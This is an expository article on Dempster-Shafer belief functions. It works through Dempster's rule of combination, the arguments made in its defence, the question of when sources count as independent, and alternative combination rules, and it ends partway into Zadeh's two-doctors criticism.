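# Dempster's Rule of Combination and the Classical Criticisms of Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions

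## Belief functions and how Dempster's rule combines them

Dempster-Shafer theory, also called evidence theory or the theory of belief functions, is a mathematical framework for reasoning from partial or unreliable evidence. A probability distribution over a finite set of possibilities assigns a number to each one, whereas a belief function can assign weight to a group of possibilities without specifying how that weight divides among them. Dempster's rule of combination merges several independent pieces of evidence into a single assessment. The rule is short enough to apply by hand, and philosophers, statisticians and engineers have argued about it since the late 1970s.

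*Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2021) illustrates the use of group weights with a murder that has three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A short-sighted witness saw the murderer and can report only that it was a man. There is a 20% chance that the witness was drunk, in which case the report is worthless. The testimony gives no reason to prefer Peter to John or John to Peter, but a probability distribution over the three suspects still needs a separate number for each man. Those numbers must come from something other than the testimony, such as a prior opinion or a decision to divide the weight equally. In Dempster-Shafer theory, the investigator puts 0.8 on the set {Peter, John} and 0.2 on the set of all three suspects, without dividing the 0.8 between Peter and John.

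### Origins

Arthur Dempster, a statistician at Harvard, came to the idea in the 1960s while trying to draw probabilistic conclusions about an unknown parameter from data without first assuming a prior distribution for it, a project he took over from R. A. Fisher. *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (Dempster, 1967) starts with an ordinary probability measure on one space and a mapping that sends each point of that space to a set of points in a second space. In the murder case, the first space is {sober, drunk}, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the mapping sends "sober" to {Peter, John} and "drunk" to all three suspects. Because the mapping yields sets, a statement about the second space has a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one. The lower probability is the total probability of the points whose sets lie wholly inside the statement, and the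 upper probability is the total probability of the points whose sets overlap it. The same paper contains the rule for combining independent sources.

Glenn Shafer attended Dempster's course on inference in 1971 and began studying these papers intensively that summer. By his own account in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016), he soon cared less about their statistics than about their calculus of belief, and he saw no reason to confine that calculus to statistical data. His 1973 doctoral dissertation renamed Dempster's lower probabilities "degrees of belief" and kept "probability" for objective chances. His 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, dropped most of the statistics and the harder mathematics, and it reached a readership in engineering and computer science that Dempster's articles never had. Jeff Barnett, a researcher at the aerospace company Northrop,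 coined the name "Dempster-Shafer" at a conference in 1981.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory starts from a question with exactly one correct answer. The frame, usually written Θ, is a set of mutually exclusive answers that the analyst assumes includes the correct one. That assumption can be wrong, and Denœux points to industrial disasters that happened because nobody had listed the scenario that occurred. The frame must also be fine enough to represent what the evidence indicates. Shafer observes that if a clue suggests an inside job, the frame has to distinguish burglars who were insiders from those who were not.

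A mass function m gives every subset of the frame Θ a number between 0 and 1. The numbers sum to 1, and in Shafer's version of the theory the empty set gets 0. The mass m(A) is the weight the evidence gives to A itself and not to any smaller set within it. A subset with positive mass is called a focal set. A frame with n elements has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty subsets, so a frame of ten has 1,023, but most bodies of evidence need only a few focal sets.

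Two further functions come from m by addition. The belief in A is the total mass on nonempty sets that lie inside A. The plausibility of A is the total mass on sets that overlap A:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all nonempty B ⊆ A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all B with B ∩ A ≠ ∅

Belief measures how far the evidence supports A, and plausibility measures how far the evidence fails to count against A. In the murder case, Bel({Peter, John}) = 0.8 and Pl({Peter, John}) = 1. For Peter alone, belief is 0 and plausibility is 1. For Mary alone, belief is 0 and plausibility is 0.2.

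Every focal set either overlaps A or lies entirely outside it, so Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A). But belief in a statement and belief in its negation need not sum to 1. The belief that Peter did it is 0, and the belief that he did not is also 0, because no focal set excludes him. A probability of 0 for "Peter did it" would force a probability of 1 for "Peter did not". Belief functions have no such constraint, so they can distinguish lack of support from disproof.

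The functions m, Bel and Pl contain the same information in different forms. If we know Bel for every set, we can compute m by subtraction. For a two-element set, m({a, b}) = Bel({a, b}) − Bel({a}) − Bel({b}), and larger sets need a longer alternating sum of Bel values.

Some special mass functions recur in the literature. The vacuous mass function puts all its mass on Θ and represents complete ignorance, so every proper subset of Θ has belief 0 and every nonempty subset has plausibility 1. A logical mass function puts all its mass on one set B and represents certainty that the answer is in B, with no further information. A Bayesian mass function has only single elements as focal sets, so belief and plausibility are the same ordinary probability.

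The vacuous mass function has an advantage over the even probability distribution that people often use for ignorance, because its results don't depend on how the frame is divided. Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*, uses the example of an attack on one of five targets, two cities and three military bases. An analyst who knows nothing gives the bases a probability of 1/2 when spreading probability evenly over "city" and "base", but 3/5 when spreading it evenly over the five targets. The vacuous mass function gives "base" a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 on either frame.

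### The rule

Suppose that two independent sources bear on the same question, with mass functions m1 and m2. Dempster's rule merges them in four steps. Take every pair made of a focal set B of m1 and a focal set C of m2, and multiply the masses. Assign the product to the intersection B ∩ C, the answers that both sets allow. Add up the products that land on the empty set because B and C have no element in common; this total is the conflict, K. Discard it, and divide everything that remains by 1 − K so that the masses again sum to 1. This last step is normalisation. In symbols, for every nonempty set A,

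(m1 ⊕ m2)(A) = [ Σ m1(B) · m2(C), over pairs with B ∩ C = A ] / (1 − K)

K = Σ m1(B) · m2(C), over pairs with B ∩ C = ∅

In this example, the frame is Θ = {a, b, c}. The first source supports a and, more weakly, the pair {a, b}, with m1({a}) = 0.5, m1({a, b}) = 0.3 and m1(Θ) = 0.2. The second source gives some support to b and is otherwise uninformative, with m2({b}) = 0.4 and m2(Θ) = 0.6. Multiplying each mass in m1 by each mass in m2 gives the following products.

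| | m2({b}) = 0.4 | m2(Θ) = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| m1({a}) = 0.5 | ∅: 0.20 | {a}: 0.30 |
| m1({a, b}) = 0.3 | {b}: 0.12 | {a, b}: 0.18 |
| m1(Θ) = 0.2 | {b}: 0.08 | Θ: 0.12 |

Only one pair clashes, {a} with {b}, so K = 0.2. The set {b} collects two products, 0.12 and 0.08. Dividing by 0.8 gives

m({a}) = 0.30 / 0.8 = 0.375

m({b}) = 0.20 / 0.8 = 0.25

m({a, b}) = 0.18 / 0.8 = 0.225

m(Θ) = 0.12 / 0.8 = 0.15

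Belief and plausibility then follow by adding up the relevant masses.

| Set | Bel | Pl |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| {b} | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| {c} | 0 | 0.15 |
| {a, b} | 0.85 | 1 |
| {a, c} | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| {b, c} | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Θ | 1 | 1 |

Belief in a has dropped from 0.5 under the first source to 0.375, because the second source supports b. The plausibility of c has also dropped, to 0.15, from 0.2 under the first source and 0.6 under the second. Neither source put mass on {c} itself, but each put some on sets that exclude c, and the rule combines this evidence against c.

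Here normalisation multiplies the surviving masses by 1.25, but the factor can be much larger. In another of Pichon's examples, two spies report on the five targets. The first puts 0.9 on a set of one base and one city, and the remaining 0.1 on the whole frame. If the second puts 0.8 on a set that shares only the base, and 0.2 on the whole frame, there is no conflict and the shared base receives 0.72. If the second spy's set instead has no target in common with the first's, the 0.72 is conflict. The remaining masses are 0.18 on the first spy's set, 0.08 on the second's and 0.02 on the whole frame, and dividing by 0.28 turns these into about 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. Most of the controversy about conflicting evidence concerns jumps like the first set's rise from 0.18 to 0.64.

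### Formal properties

The order of combination makes no difference. Swapping two sources just swaps the rows and columns of the table. For three or more sources, the proof uses a fourth function, the commonality Q(A), which is the total mass on sets that contain A. An intersection B ∩ C contains A exactly when B and C each contain A, so the sum of products over such pairs factorises, and the commonality of the combination is Q1(A) · Q2(A) / (1 − K). Since multiplication does not depend on order, neither does the rule. In the example, Q1({a, b}) = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and Q2({a, b}) = 0.6. Their product divided by 0.8 is 0.375, which equals the sum of the combined masses on {a, b} and Θ, 0.225 + 0.15. Dempster gave this product form in his 1967 paper and recommended it as a convenient way to store a source for later combination.

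For a single element, commonality and plausibility are equal, since a set overlaps {a} exactly when it contains a. So the plausibilities of single elements also multiply, up to the common factor. The first source gives a, b and c plausibilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and the second gives 0.6, 1 and 0.6. The products are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.12, and dividing by 0.8 gives the table's values of 0.75, 0.625 and 0.15. Denœux stresses the practical value of this property. The full rule can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the frame, but an analyst who wants only the most plausible element can find it in time proportional to the number of elements.

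Normalising after each combination also gives the same result as normalising once at the end, because the factors 1 − K multiply. If a third source with m3({c}) = 0.5 and m3(Θ) = 0.5 is added to the example, the new conflict is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425, because {a}, {b} and {a, b} all exclude c. The overall conflict among the three sources is 1 − 0.8 × 0.575 = 0.54. Total conflict never decreases as sources are added, so a high K among twenty sources is weaker evidence that something has gone wrong than the same K between two.

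The vacuous mass function, which represents a source with no information, assigns mass 1 to Θ. Combining it with another mass function leaves the other unchanged, because the intersection of each focal set with Θ is the set itself, each product is the original mass times 1, and K = 0. Averaging the two would instead shift some of the original mass to Θ.

The rule is undefined when K = 1. If one source puts all its mass on {a} and the other puts all of its mass on {b}, every product of masses falls on the empty set, and normalising would divide zero by zero. The rule gives a definite result if the sources overlap even slightly.

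When both mass functions are logical, one with all its mass on a set B and the other with all its mass on an overlapping set C, their combination has all its mass on B ∩ C. Dempster's rule thus includes the ordinary logic of elimination as a special case. It also includes a rule for combining testimony. If two sources support the same set A with masses p1 and p2 and assign the rest to Θ, the combined mass on A is 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2). According to Shafer, the English bishop George Hooper published this formula for concurring witnesses in 1699.

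Hooper's formula also shows why the independence assumption matters. Combining the second source of the running example with a copy of itself raises the mass on {b} from 0.4 to 0.64, and ten copies raise it to about 0.99. This increase is reasonable if the ten reports come from unconnected observers but plainly wrong if ten people are passing on the same report, and the mass functions don't indicate which case applies.

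### Single elements, conditioning and Bayes

When both mass functions are Bayesian, the only overlapping pairs match an element with itself, so the rule reduces to multiplying the two distributions element by element and rescaling. With p1 = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and p2 = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) over a, b and c, the products are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.04, which sum to 0.32. Dividing by this sum gives (0.3125, 0.5625, 0.125).

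This is the arithmetic of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities from new data. Let p1 be the prior distribution, and suppose an observation has probability 0.1 if a is true, 0.3 if b is true and 0.1 if c is true. Rescaled to sum to 1, these likelihoods are p2, so the combination is the Bayesian posterior. Dempster noted this case at the end of the 1967 paper, where treating the prior as one source and the sample as another gives the product of prior and likelihood.

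The conflict K in this calculation is 0.68, although the two distributions do not disagree strongly. Even two identical distributions that give 1/3 to each of a, b and c have K = 2/3. With Bayesian mass functions, K therefore reflects the spread of each distribution as well as any disagreement between them.

If either source is Bayesian, the combined result is too, because the intersection of a single-element set with any set is either that single-element set or empty. The combined mass on an element x is proportional to p(x) · Pl2({x}). In the running example, the second source has plausibilities 0.6, 1 and 0.6. Combining it with p1 gives products of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.12, which normalize to probabilities of 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. A full probability distribution therefore remains one after it is combined with any later evidence that Dempster's rule can handle.

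Conditioning, the operation of learning for certain that the answer lies in some set B, needs no rule of its own. In Dempster's conditioning one combines m with the logical mass function on B. Each mass m(C) moves to C ∩ B, and masses on sets that miss B become conflict. Since those masses add up to 1 − Pl(B), normalisation divides by Pl(B), and the result is

Pl(A | B) = Pl(A ∩ B) / Pl(B)

If m is Bayesian, Pl is a probability and this formula is the usual definition of conditional probability. For example, conditioning the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) on {b, c} gives 0.6 for b and 0.4 for c.

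The same formula applies when there is mass on larger sets, but the results can look less familiar. Suppose that, after the combination worked out above, someone learns for certain that a is false. The 0.375 on {a} disappears, the 0.25 on {b} stays, the 0.225 on {a, b} moves to {b}, and the 0.15 on Θ moves to {b, c}. After division by 0.625, m({b}) = 0.76 and m({b, c}) = 0.24, so belief in b rises from 0.25 to 0.76. Much of the increase comes from the mass on {a, b}, none of which counted as support for b until a was ruled out. Someone who thinks of that 0.225 as probability, an unknown share of which may already have belonged to a, will object to moving all of it to b.

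### The steps in dispute

Nobody contests this arithmetic, but people disagree about when to apply it and what the numbers mean. Multiplying masses presupposes independent sources. Shafer's 1976 book required only that they rest on "entirely distinct bodies of evidence", which many readers found too vague to use. In their foreword to Yager and Liu's *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (2007), Dempster and Shafer conceded that people were still asking how to recognise independence. Critics also object that normalisation erases the conflict between sources, and the most famous example, by Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, involves two doctors who disagree. Some critics would move the conflicting mass to other sets, while Philippe Smets, a Belgian physician and statistician, preferred to leave it on the empty set. Some readers interpret Bel as a lower bound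 on an unknown probability, but Shafer and Denœux hold that bounds on probabilities belong to a different theory. Dempster had already compared his own method of conditioning with one that takes the extremes over all compatible probabilities in his 1967 paper, and found that his gave the narrower interval. Shafer's book dealt with judging evidence and did not treat decisions, so later authors had to choose between working with belief and plausibility directly and first converting them into a single probability distribution.

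## The case for Dempster's rule: sources that may be unreliable

Defenders of Dempster's rule usually begin with a witness who may be unreliable. In *Probability judgement*, Shafer (2016) imagines that a friend, Betty, tells him that a limb has fallen on his car. He gives her a 0.9 probability of being reliable. If she is, a limb did fall. If she isn't, her statement tells him nothing, because an unreliable witness can still happen to be right. As with the murder witness who may have been drunk, 0.9 of his belief goes to "a limb fell" and the remaining 0.1 stays on the whole frame, so his belief that no limb fell is 0. The 0.9 is a probability about Betty's reliability, and it becomes a degree of belief about the car only because of what she said.

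Suppose a second friend, Sally, is also reliable with probability 0.9 and independently says the same thing. The probability that at least one of them is reliable is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, and if either is reliable, a limb fell. This is Hooper's formula for concurring witnesses.

The case is harder when Sally says that no limb fell. Let p1 be the probability that Betty is reliable and p2 the probability that Sally is. Before either speaks, there are four possibilities, since each may be reliable or not. Because their reliabilities are independent, the probability of each possibility is the product of Betty's probability and Sally's.

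| | Sally reliable | Sally unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Betty reliable | p1p2: cannot be so | p1(1 − p2): a limb fell |
| Betty unreliable | (1 − p1)p2: no limb fell | (1 − p1)(1 − p2): nothing follows |

Two reliable witnesses cannot contradict each other, so the contradiction rules out the top left cell. Shafer does what anyone does with a probability distribution on learning that an event did not occur: he drops the event and divides the rest by what remains, 1 − p1p2. Belief that a limb fell becomes

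p1(1 − p2) / (1 − p1p2)

When both reliabilities are 0.9, the belief that a limb fell is 0.09/0.19, or 0.474. The belief that no limb fell is also 0.474, and 0.053 stays uncommitted. When Betty's reliability is 0.9 and Sally's is 0.6, the belief that a limb fell is 0.783, the belief that no limb fell is 0.130, and 0.087 stays uncommitted.

Dempster's rule gives exactly these results, with K = p1p2. On this reading, normalisation is ordinary conditioning, applied to the witnesses' reliability and not to the car. The discarded 0.81 is the prior probability that both witnesses are reliable, which their contradiction has shown to be false. Critics complain that the rule throws conflict away, but here the disagreement lowers the probability that Betty is reliable from 0.9 to 0.474. Likewise, if a witness says something that the listener knows to be untrue, conditioning leaves only the possibility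 that she is unreliable, and her testimony yields the vacuous mass function.

### Randomly coded messages

A witness of this kind can only produce a mass function that puts mass on one set besides the frame. Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* covers the general case with a story about coded messages. Betty knows the true answer to a question and chooses a true message about it, of the form "the answer is in L". Sally picks a code at random from a list, independently of the message, and sends the message in that code. The receiver knows the list and the probability of each code, but not which code Sally picked. He decodes what he received with every code on the list, and each code yields a set of answers. The mass on a set is the total probability of the codes that yield it.

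The first source in the running example would arise from three codes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, if decoding with them gave {a}, {a, b} and the whole frame respectively. The second would arise from two codes with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, which give {b} and the whole frame. If Sally draws the two codes independently, she draws the pair that gives {a} and {b} with probability 0.2. But both original messages were true, so they cannot contradict each other, and Sally cannot have used that pair. Conditioning on this fact means dividing the products for the other pairs by 0.8, as in the worked example.

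The conditioning is legitimate only if the messages are not chosen in a misleading way. If Betty knew which code Sally would use, she could pick a true message that came out false under most of the other codes. Shafer therefore assumes that Betty chooses the message without knowing the codes. She may still mislead the receiver by accident, but not systematically.

### Probability as something people construct

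These stories matter to Shafer because he holds what he calls a constructive view of probability. In his account, probability theory describes one special situation, a game of chance with known odds, where long-run frequency, fair price and reasonable belief coincide. Few real problems are like this, so people apply the theory by comparing their evidence with examples from the special situation and judging where it fits. A Bayesian compares the evidence with urns and coins of known composition, while someone who works with belief functions compares it with witnesses of known reliability or codes drawn at known odds.

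The comparison class for Betty is therefore a set of similar witnesses who said all sorts of things, and possibly none of them ever mentioned a limb. Shafer would have to know far more to state the probability that a limb fell, and he thinks that such a probability often does not exist. Suppose that we did have one, that limbs fall on 1 car in 100 on a day like this, and that an unreliable witness reports a fallen limb half the time. The probability that Betty is reliable, given what she said, is then 0.009/0.059, about 0.15 instead of 0.9. Anyone with good evidence for those extra numbers should use them, as Shafer accepts. He concedes that Judea Pearl's objection (that people care whether a claim is true, not whether the evidence proves it) is then "very cogent". His defence covers the cases in which the extra numbers would have to be invented.

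He tried the method on his own house in Kansas to work out which was built first, the section with a concrete floor or the one with an oak floor. He scored five pieces of evidence. Stubs in the attic (0.80) and a neighbour's belief that the building began as a quarry office (0.08) each pointed to the concrete section. The concrete under the partition between the two sections seemed to belong to the concrete floor (0.98). This settled the order only when combined with evidence that the partition had once been an outside wall (0.80) or that the footing under the oak floor was too weak for an outside wall (0.50).

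All five could be true together, so there was no conflict. The evidence fails to show that concrete came first only if two conditions both hold. The attic and the neighbour must both provide no information, which has probability 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.184, and the concrete under the partition must be either misleading or unsupported, which has probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.118. Belief that concrete came first is therefore 1 − 0.184 × 0.118, or 0.98. A Bayesian analysis gave the same result, with priors and likelihoods that Shafer also had to estimate by judgement.

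When the psychologist Amos Tversky asked whether the theory was meant to describe how people reason or to prescribe how they should, Shafer answered that it did neither. He regarded both it and Bayesian theory as tools that might or might not produce a persuasive argument in a given problem. But if the rule's value depends on how good the analogy is, a defender can answer almost any counterexample by saying that the analogy was poor. Critics therefore have reason to ask for conditions they can check in advance.

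### Justifications from axioms

Other defenders list properties that any sensible way of combining evidence should have, and prove that only Dempster's rule has them. Nic Wilson's first argument of this kind concerned simple testimony. Suppose that Betty and Sally contradict each other and we then learn that Sally is unreliable. The contradiction no longer counts against Betty, so our trust in her should return to its original value, p1. Likewise, if we learn that Betty is unreliable, our trust in Sally should return to p2. Write x, y and z for the probabilities that only Betty, only Sally and neither is reliable. The two requirements are then x/(x + z) = p1 and y/(y + z) = p2. Since Betty and Sally cannot both be reliable, x + y + z = 1, and it follows that x = p1(1 − p2)/(1 − p1p2), which is Dempster's answer.

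Wilson's *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (1993) extended the approach from simple testimony to the complete rule. It defined precisely what a combination rule is and showed that only Dempster's rule satisfies two assumptions, one of them expressed through Bayesian conditioning. Wilson saw it as a benefit that this makes the independence assumptions explicit. Shafer prefers a single judgement of independence, made before the witnesses speak, because he finds judgements of conditional independence slippery. He notes that other writers have made the opposite judgements with equal plausibility.

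Smets wanted a justification that did not rely on underlying probabilities. Klawonn and Smets (1992), in *The Dynamic of Belief in the Transferable Belief Model and Specialization-Generalization Matrices*, assume that new evidence can only make belief more specific. Mass on a set A may stay on A or move to subsets of A, but nowhere else. This assumption alone excludes averaging, which can leave mass on a set that one source has ruled out. It also excludes any rule that moves mass to a larger set.

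Klawonn and Smets next consider what happens when someone learns for certain that the answer is in C. The plausibility of everything outside C must drop to 0. Many ways of moving mass would achieve that, so they choose among them by a principle of minimal commitment, under which no set gets more support than the evidence justifies. The principle selects the movement that leaves every plausibility as high as possible. That movement is Dempster's conditioning, which sends the mass on each set A to A ∩ C and not to any smaller set. For example, if someone learns only that c is false, the principle rules out moving mass from {a, b, c} to {a}.

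The final requirement is that hearing a report and then learning that the answer is in C must give the same result as learning C first. Suppose that the report would give a person who knows nothing the mass function m. The requirement then implies that the report must divide any mass already on C among subsets of C in the proportions of m conditioned on C. Doing this for every set gives Dempster's products.

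Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, use least commitment in another way. They rewrite a mass function as a list of weights, one for each set other than the frame. If a source puts mass 1 − w on a set A and leaves w on the frame, A has the weight w, so a low weight means strong evidence. Every mass function that leaves some mass on the frame breaks down uniquely into simple pieces of this kind, although some may need a weight above 1. Smets interpreted such a weight as a debt of belief, which evidence for the set must cancel before belief in it can begin. The unnormalised form of Dempster's rule multiplies the two sources' weights for each set.

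Pichon and Denœux consider rules that combine the weights set by set, and they require that a source with no information change nothing. Among these rules, the one that multiplies the weights is the least committed. The rule that takes the smaller weight does not meet this requirement. A source with no information has weight 1 everywhere, so combining with it would reduce every weight above 1 to 1, which cancels every debt of belief.

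Pichon and Denœux point out that the earlier algebraic proofs, though loosely worded, establish the rule without normalisation, which leaves the conflict on the empty set. Klawonn and Smets's axioms therefore give no reason to divide by 1 − K, a complaint Shafer made about Smets's work. Because the arguments from witnesses and codes do supply a reason, the two kinds of defence support somewhat different rules, although both multiply the masses and require independent sources.

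### What independence requires

For randomly coded messages, independence requires that Sally draw the codes independently and that the messages not interact in a biased way. Without codes, the condition is harder to state. Klawonn and Smets call a new piece of evidence distinct from the existing evidence if no informative piece of evidence follows from both. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies of Evidence*, gives the working idea that no elementary item of evidence should count twice.

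In Shafer's example of a hidden overlap, Betty and Sally each testify that they heard a burglar in his house, but both might have heard a dog. For illustration, suppose each is reliable about having heard an intruder of some kind with probability 0.9, and other evidence gives 0.6 to there being no dog. Each woman's testimony then supports "burglar" to degree 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Combining the two by Dempster's rule gives 0.79, but this counts the evidence about the dog twice. Shafer recommends adding the dog to the frame and sorting the evidence into three independent items. The two witnesses together give 0.99 to "burglar or dog" and the evidence about the dog gives 0.6 to "no dog", so belief in a burglar is 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. With many more witnesses, the first calculation would approach 1, while the second could never exceed 0.6.

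Independent sources can have identical mass functions. In *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, Daniel makes this point in reply to an anonymous reviewer who took two sources for dependent merely because their values were equal. His example is the weather in Brest on 1 April 1910, as judged from a forecast, a postcard and a photograph, which may agree exactly and still be separate evidence. Conversely, two X-rays from one session are largely the same evidence even if the pictures differ, and so are readings from several sensors that measure the same property. Engineers often treat such sensors as independent because none of them influences another, which Daniel regards as a mistake.

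The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Bayesian theory at least provides a way to decide whether data are independent, whereas Shafer offered only intuition. Shafer replied that Bayesians need the same intuition, because they must judge that how they learned something does not itself bear on the question, and they cannot get that judgement from the formula for conditional probability.

He illustrates this with the three prisoners puzzle. One of Art, Bob and Carl, chosen at random, will be executed. A guard who may not reveal Art's fate agrees to name another prisoner who will go free, and names Carl. Combining a probability of 1/3 for each prisoner with certainty that the victim is Art or Bob gives Art a 1/2 probability of execution. But the guard would have named someone other than Art in any case. If the guard chooses at random when both Bob and Carl are to go free, Art's probability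 of execution stays at 1/3. Dempster's rule and Bayesian conditioning both give the wrong answer here because the guard's message is biased.

Agreement between sources raises a different difficulty. Dempster's rule accepts Bayesian mass functions, so it can seemingly combine two reports about a coin. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) rejects the rule partly because combining two sources that agree about a coin's bias gives a much larger bias than either reported. If each gives heads a probability of 0.6, for example, the rule gives 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69.

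Shafer's account contains a reply based on the difference between a coin's chances, which determine how the toss comes out, and the chances that Betty is reliable, which determine only how strongly her statement supports what she says. Chance cannot determine the same toss twice, so Shafer says that the rule should never combine more than one belief function based on the chances of the outcome itself. The reply is sound, but it limits where the rule applies. The same masses, 0.6 on heads and 0.4 on tails, can report a known chance or come from an ambiguous message. Combining two such belief functions gives 0.69 for heads, which is defensible only in the second case.

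Frans Voorbraak, whom Klawonn and Smets list among the critics, raised this kind of worry in 1991, using randomly coded messages to make the rule's requirements precise. He concluded that the rule applies to rather few situations, and that meeting the requirements may still not guarantee a valid result. In his example, one source puts 1/2 on {a} and 1/2 on {b, c}, and another puts 1/2 on {a, b} and 1/2 on {c}. The rule gives 1/3 to each of a, b and c. Voorbraak found this strange because the first source gives 1/2 to a alone and the second gives 1/2 to c alone, while b gets only a shared 1/2 from each.

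A defender of the rule can derive the equal result from the codes. Of the four equally likely pairs of codes, {a} with {c} is impossible, and the other three give a, b and c respectively. But the receiver has to assume an absence of bias, meaning that the three remaining pairs stay equally likely after the messages arrive. Voorbraak's example does not refute the derivation, but it shows how strong an assumption the derivation requires when the evidence did not arrive in code.

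### Overlapping evidence

Sorting evidence into independent items, as in the burglar example, requires knowing where the evidence overlaps, and often nobody does. Two experts who trained together and read the same reports may be unable to say where each of their opinions came from. Denœux designed the cautious rule for reliable sources whose overlap is unknown. It uses the same weights as Pichon and Denœux's argument, but keeps the smaller of two weights instead of multiplying them. If a source gives mass 0.4 to a set, the source and every copy of it have weight 0.6 there. The cautious rule therefore returns 0.4 however many copies are combined, whereas Dempster's rule pushes the mass towards 1 as copies are added.

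The cautious rule also avoids double counting when sources share only part of their evidence. Suppose two analysts have both read a report that supports A to degree 0.6. The first also has private evidence for A worth 0.5, and the second has private evidence worth 0.3, so their overall beliefs in A are 0.8 and 0.72. Dempster's rule would give 0.944, which counts the shared report twice. Someone who could see all three items should arrive at 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.86. The cautious rule gives 0.8. It counts the shared report once but drops the second analyst's private evidence, because the first analyst has stronger private evidence for the same set. Ten unconnected witnesses who each support A to degree 0.4 would likewise leave belief at 0.4, so the rule loses information when sources are independent.

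Denœux's own worked example has a frame {a, b, c} and two sources with no conflict between them.

| Set | Source 1 | Source 2 | Dempster's rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {b} | 0 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| {a, b} | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| {b, c} | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Whole frame | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The cautious rule gives b more belief than Dempster's rule does, 0.60 against 0.42. The first source has a weight of 7/4 on {b}, and a weight above 1 represents a debt of belief. The second source has a weight of 0.7, which represents support. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights to get 1.225, so the debt outweighs the support. The cautious rule takes the smaller weight, which keeps the support and drops the debt. Denœux acknowledges that the cautious rule is not always the more cautious of the two, but argues that the difficulty seldom arises because most mass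 functions in applications have no weights above 1. When a mass function does have such a weight, using the cautious rule to combine it with a completely uninformative source can change it.

In *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, Cattaneo changes the multiplication step. Multiplying the masses of two sources assumes that the sources are independent, but many other joint assignments are compatible with the same two mass functions. When independence is doubtful, he would choose an assignment with the least possible conflict, and among those the one whose combined result is least specific.

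If Betty and Sally are each 0.9 reliable and they agree, minimising the conflict gives a belief of 0.9, where Dempster's rule gives 0.99. If they contradict each other, the least possible conflict is 0.8, and belief is 0.5 on each side with nothing uncommitted. Dempster's rule gives 0.474 on each side and leaves 0.053 uncommitted, because it allows for the possibility that both witnesses are unreliable. Minimising the conflict reduces that possibility to zero, which is unreasonable to assume about two strangers. Cattaneo therefore keeps Dempster's rule for cases in which independence is a sensible assumption.

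## Zadeh's two doctors: is the fault in the rule or in the inputs?

Two doctors examine the same patient. The first gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The second gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. Lotfi Zadeh used this example against Dempster's rule in a 1979 Berkeley memorandum, and most later critics of the rule start with it.

The frame has three elements, meningitis, tumour and concussion, and both mass functions are Bayesian.

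| | m2({tumour}) = 0.01 | m2({concussion}) = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| m1({meningitis}) = 0.99 | ∅: 0.0099 | ∅: 0.9801 |
| m1({tumour}) = 0.01 | {tumour}: 0.0001 | ∅: 0.0099 |

Three of the four products fall on the empty set, so K = 0.9999. The only other product is the 0.0001 on tumour, and dividing it by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001, gives 1. The combination therefore makes a tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

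If each doctor gives the tumour a probability ε, the only surviving product is ε², K is 1 − ε², and the result is ε²/ε² = 1, whether ε is one in a million or one in two. The same cancellation happens if the doctors give the tumour different nonzero probabilities. If either gives it exactly 0, K is 1 and the rule gives no answer.

### Zadeh's diagnosis: missing values

Zadeh blamed normalisation. He illustrated the problem with a defence minister who asks a group of experts where in the country's waters a foreign submarine is hiding. Suppose that two of ten experts place it in a certain bay and the other eight say there is no submarine. Across all ten experts, the support for the bay is 0.2. Normalisation drops the eight who gave no location, and the support becomes 1. A defender of the rule would say that the minister chose the wrong frame, since it should have included "there is no submarine"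 as a possible answer. But Zadeh's complaint is that a reader who sees only the final 1 cannot tell that eight experts disagreed.

Zadeh (1986), in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, made the point with a database table that records the ages of five employees only as ranges: 22–26, 20–22, 30–35, 20–22 and 28–30. Two of the employees are certainly between 20 and 25, and a third may be. If a mass function gives each range its share of the rows, "between 20 and 25" has belief 2/5 and plausibility 3/5. In this model a mass function summarizes a table, and many different tables have the same summary.

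A second source adds a second column of ages. To combine the sources, we take the overlap of the two ranges in each row. If one column has 20–22 and the other has 28–30, the ranges don't overlap and the row has a missing value. Everybody has an age, so the two columns cannot both be right about that employee. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, first presented at a 1986 workshop, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) concluded that two mass functions can be combined only if some table fits both summaries with no contradictory rows.

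The doctors fail this test. In a table of 100 patients, the first doctor's column has 99 entries of meningitis and one of tumour, and the second doctor's has 99 of concussion and one of tumour. However the entries are paired, each meningitis is matched with a concussion or a tumour. At most one row is consistent, with tumour in both columns, and normalisation bases the whole result on that row.

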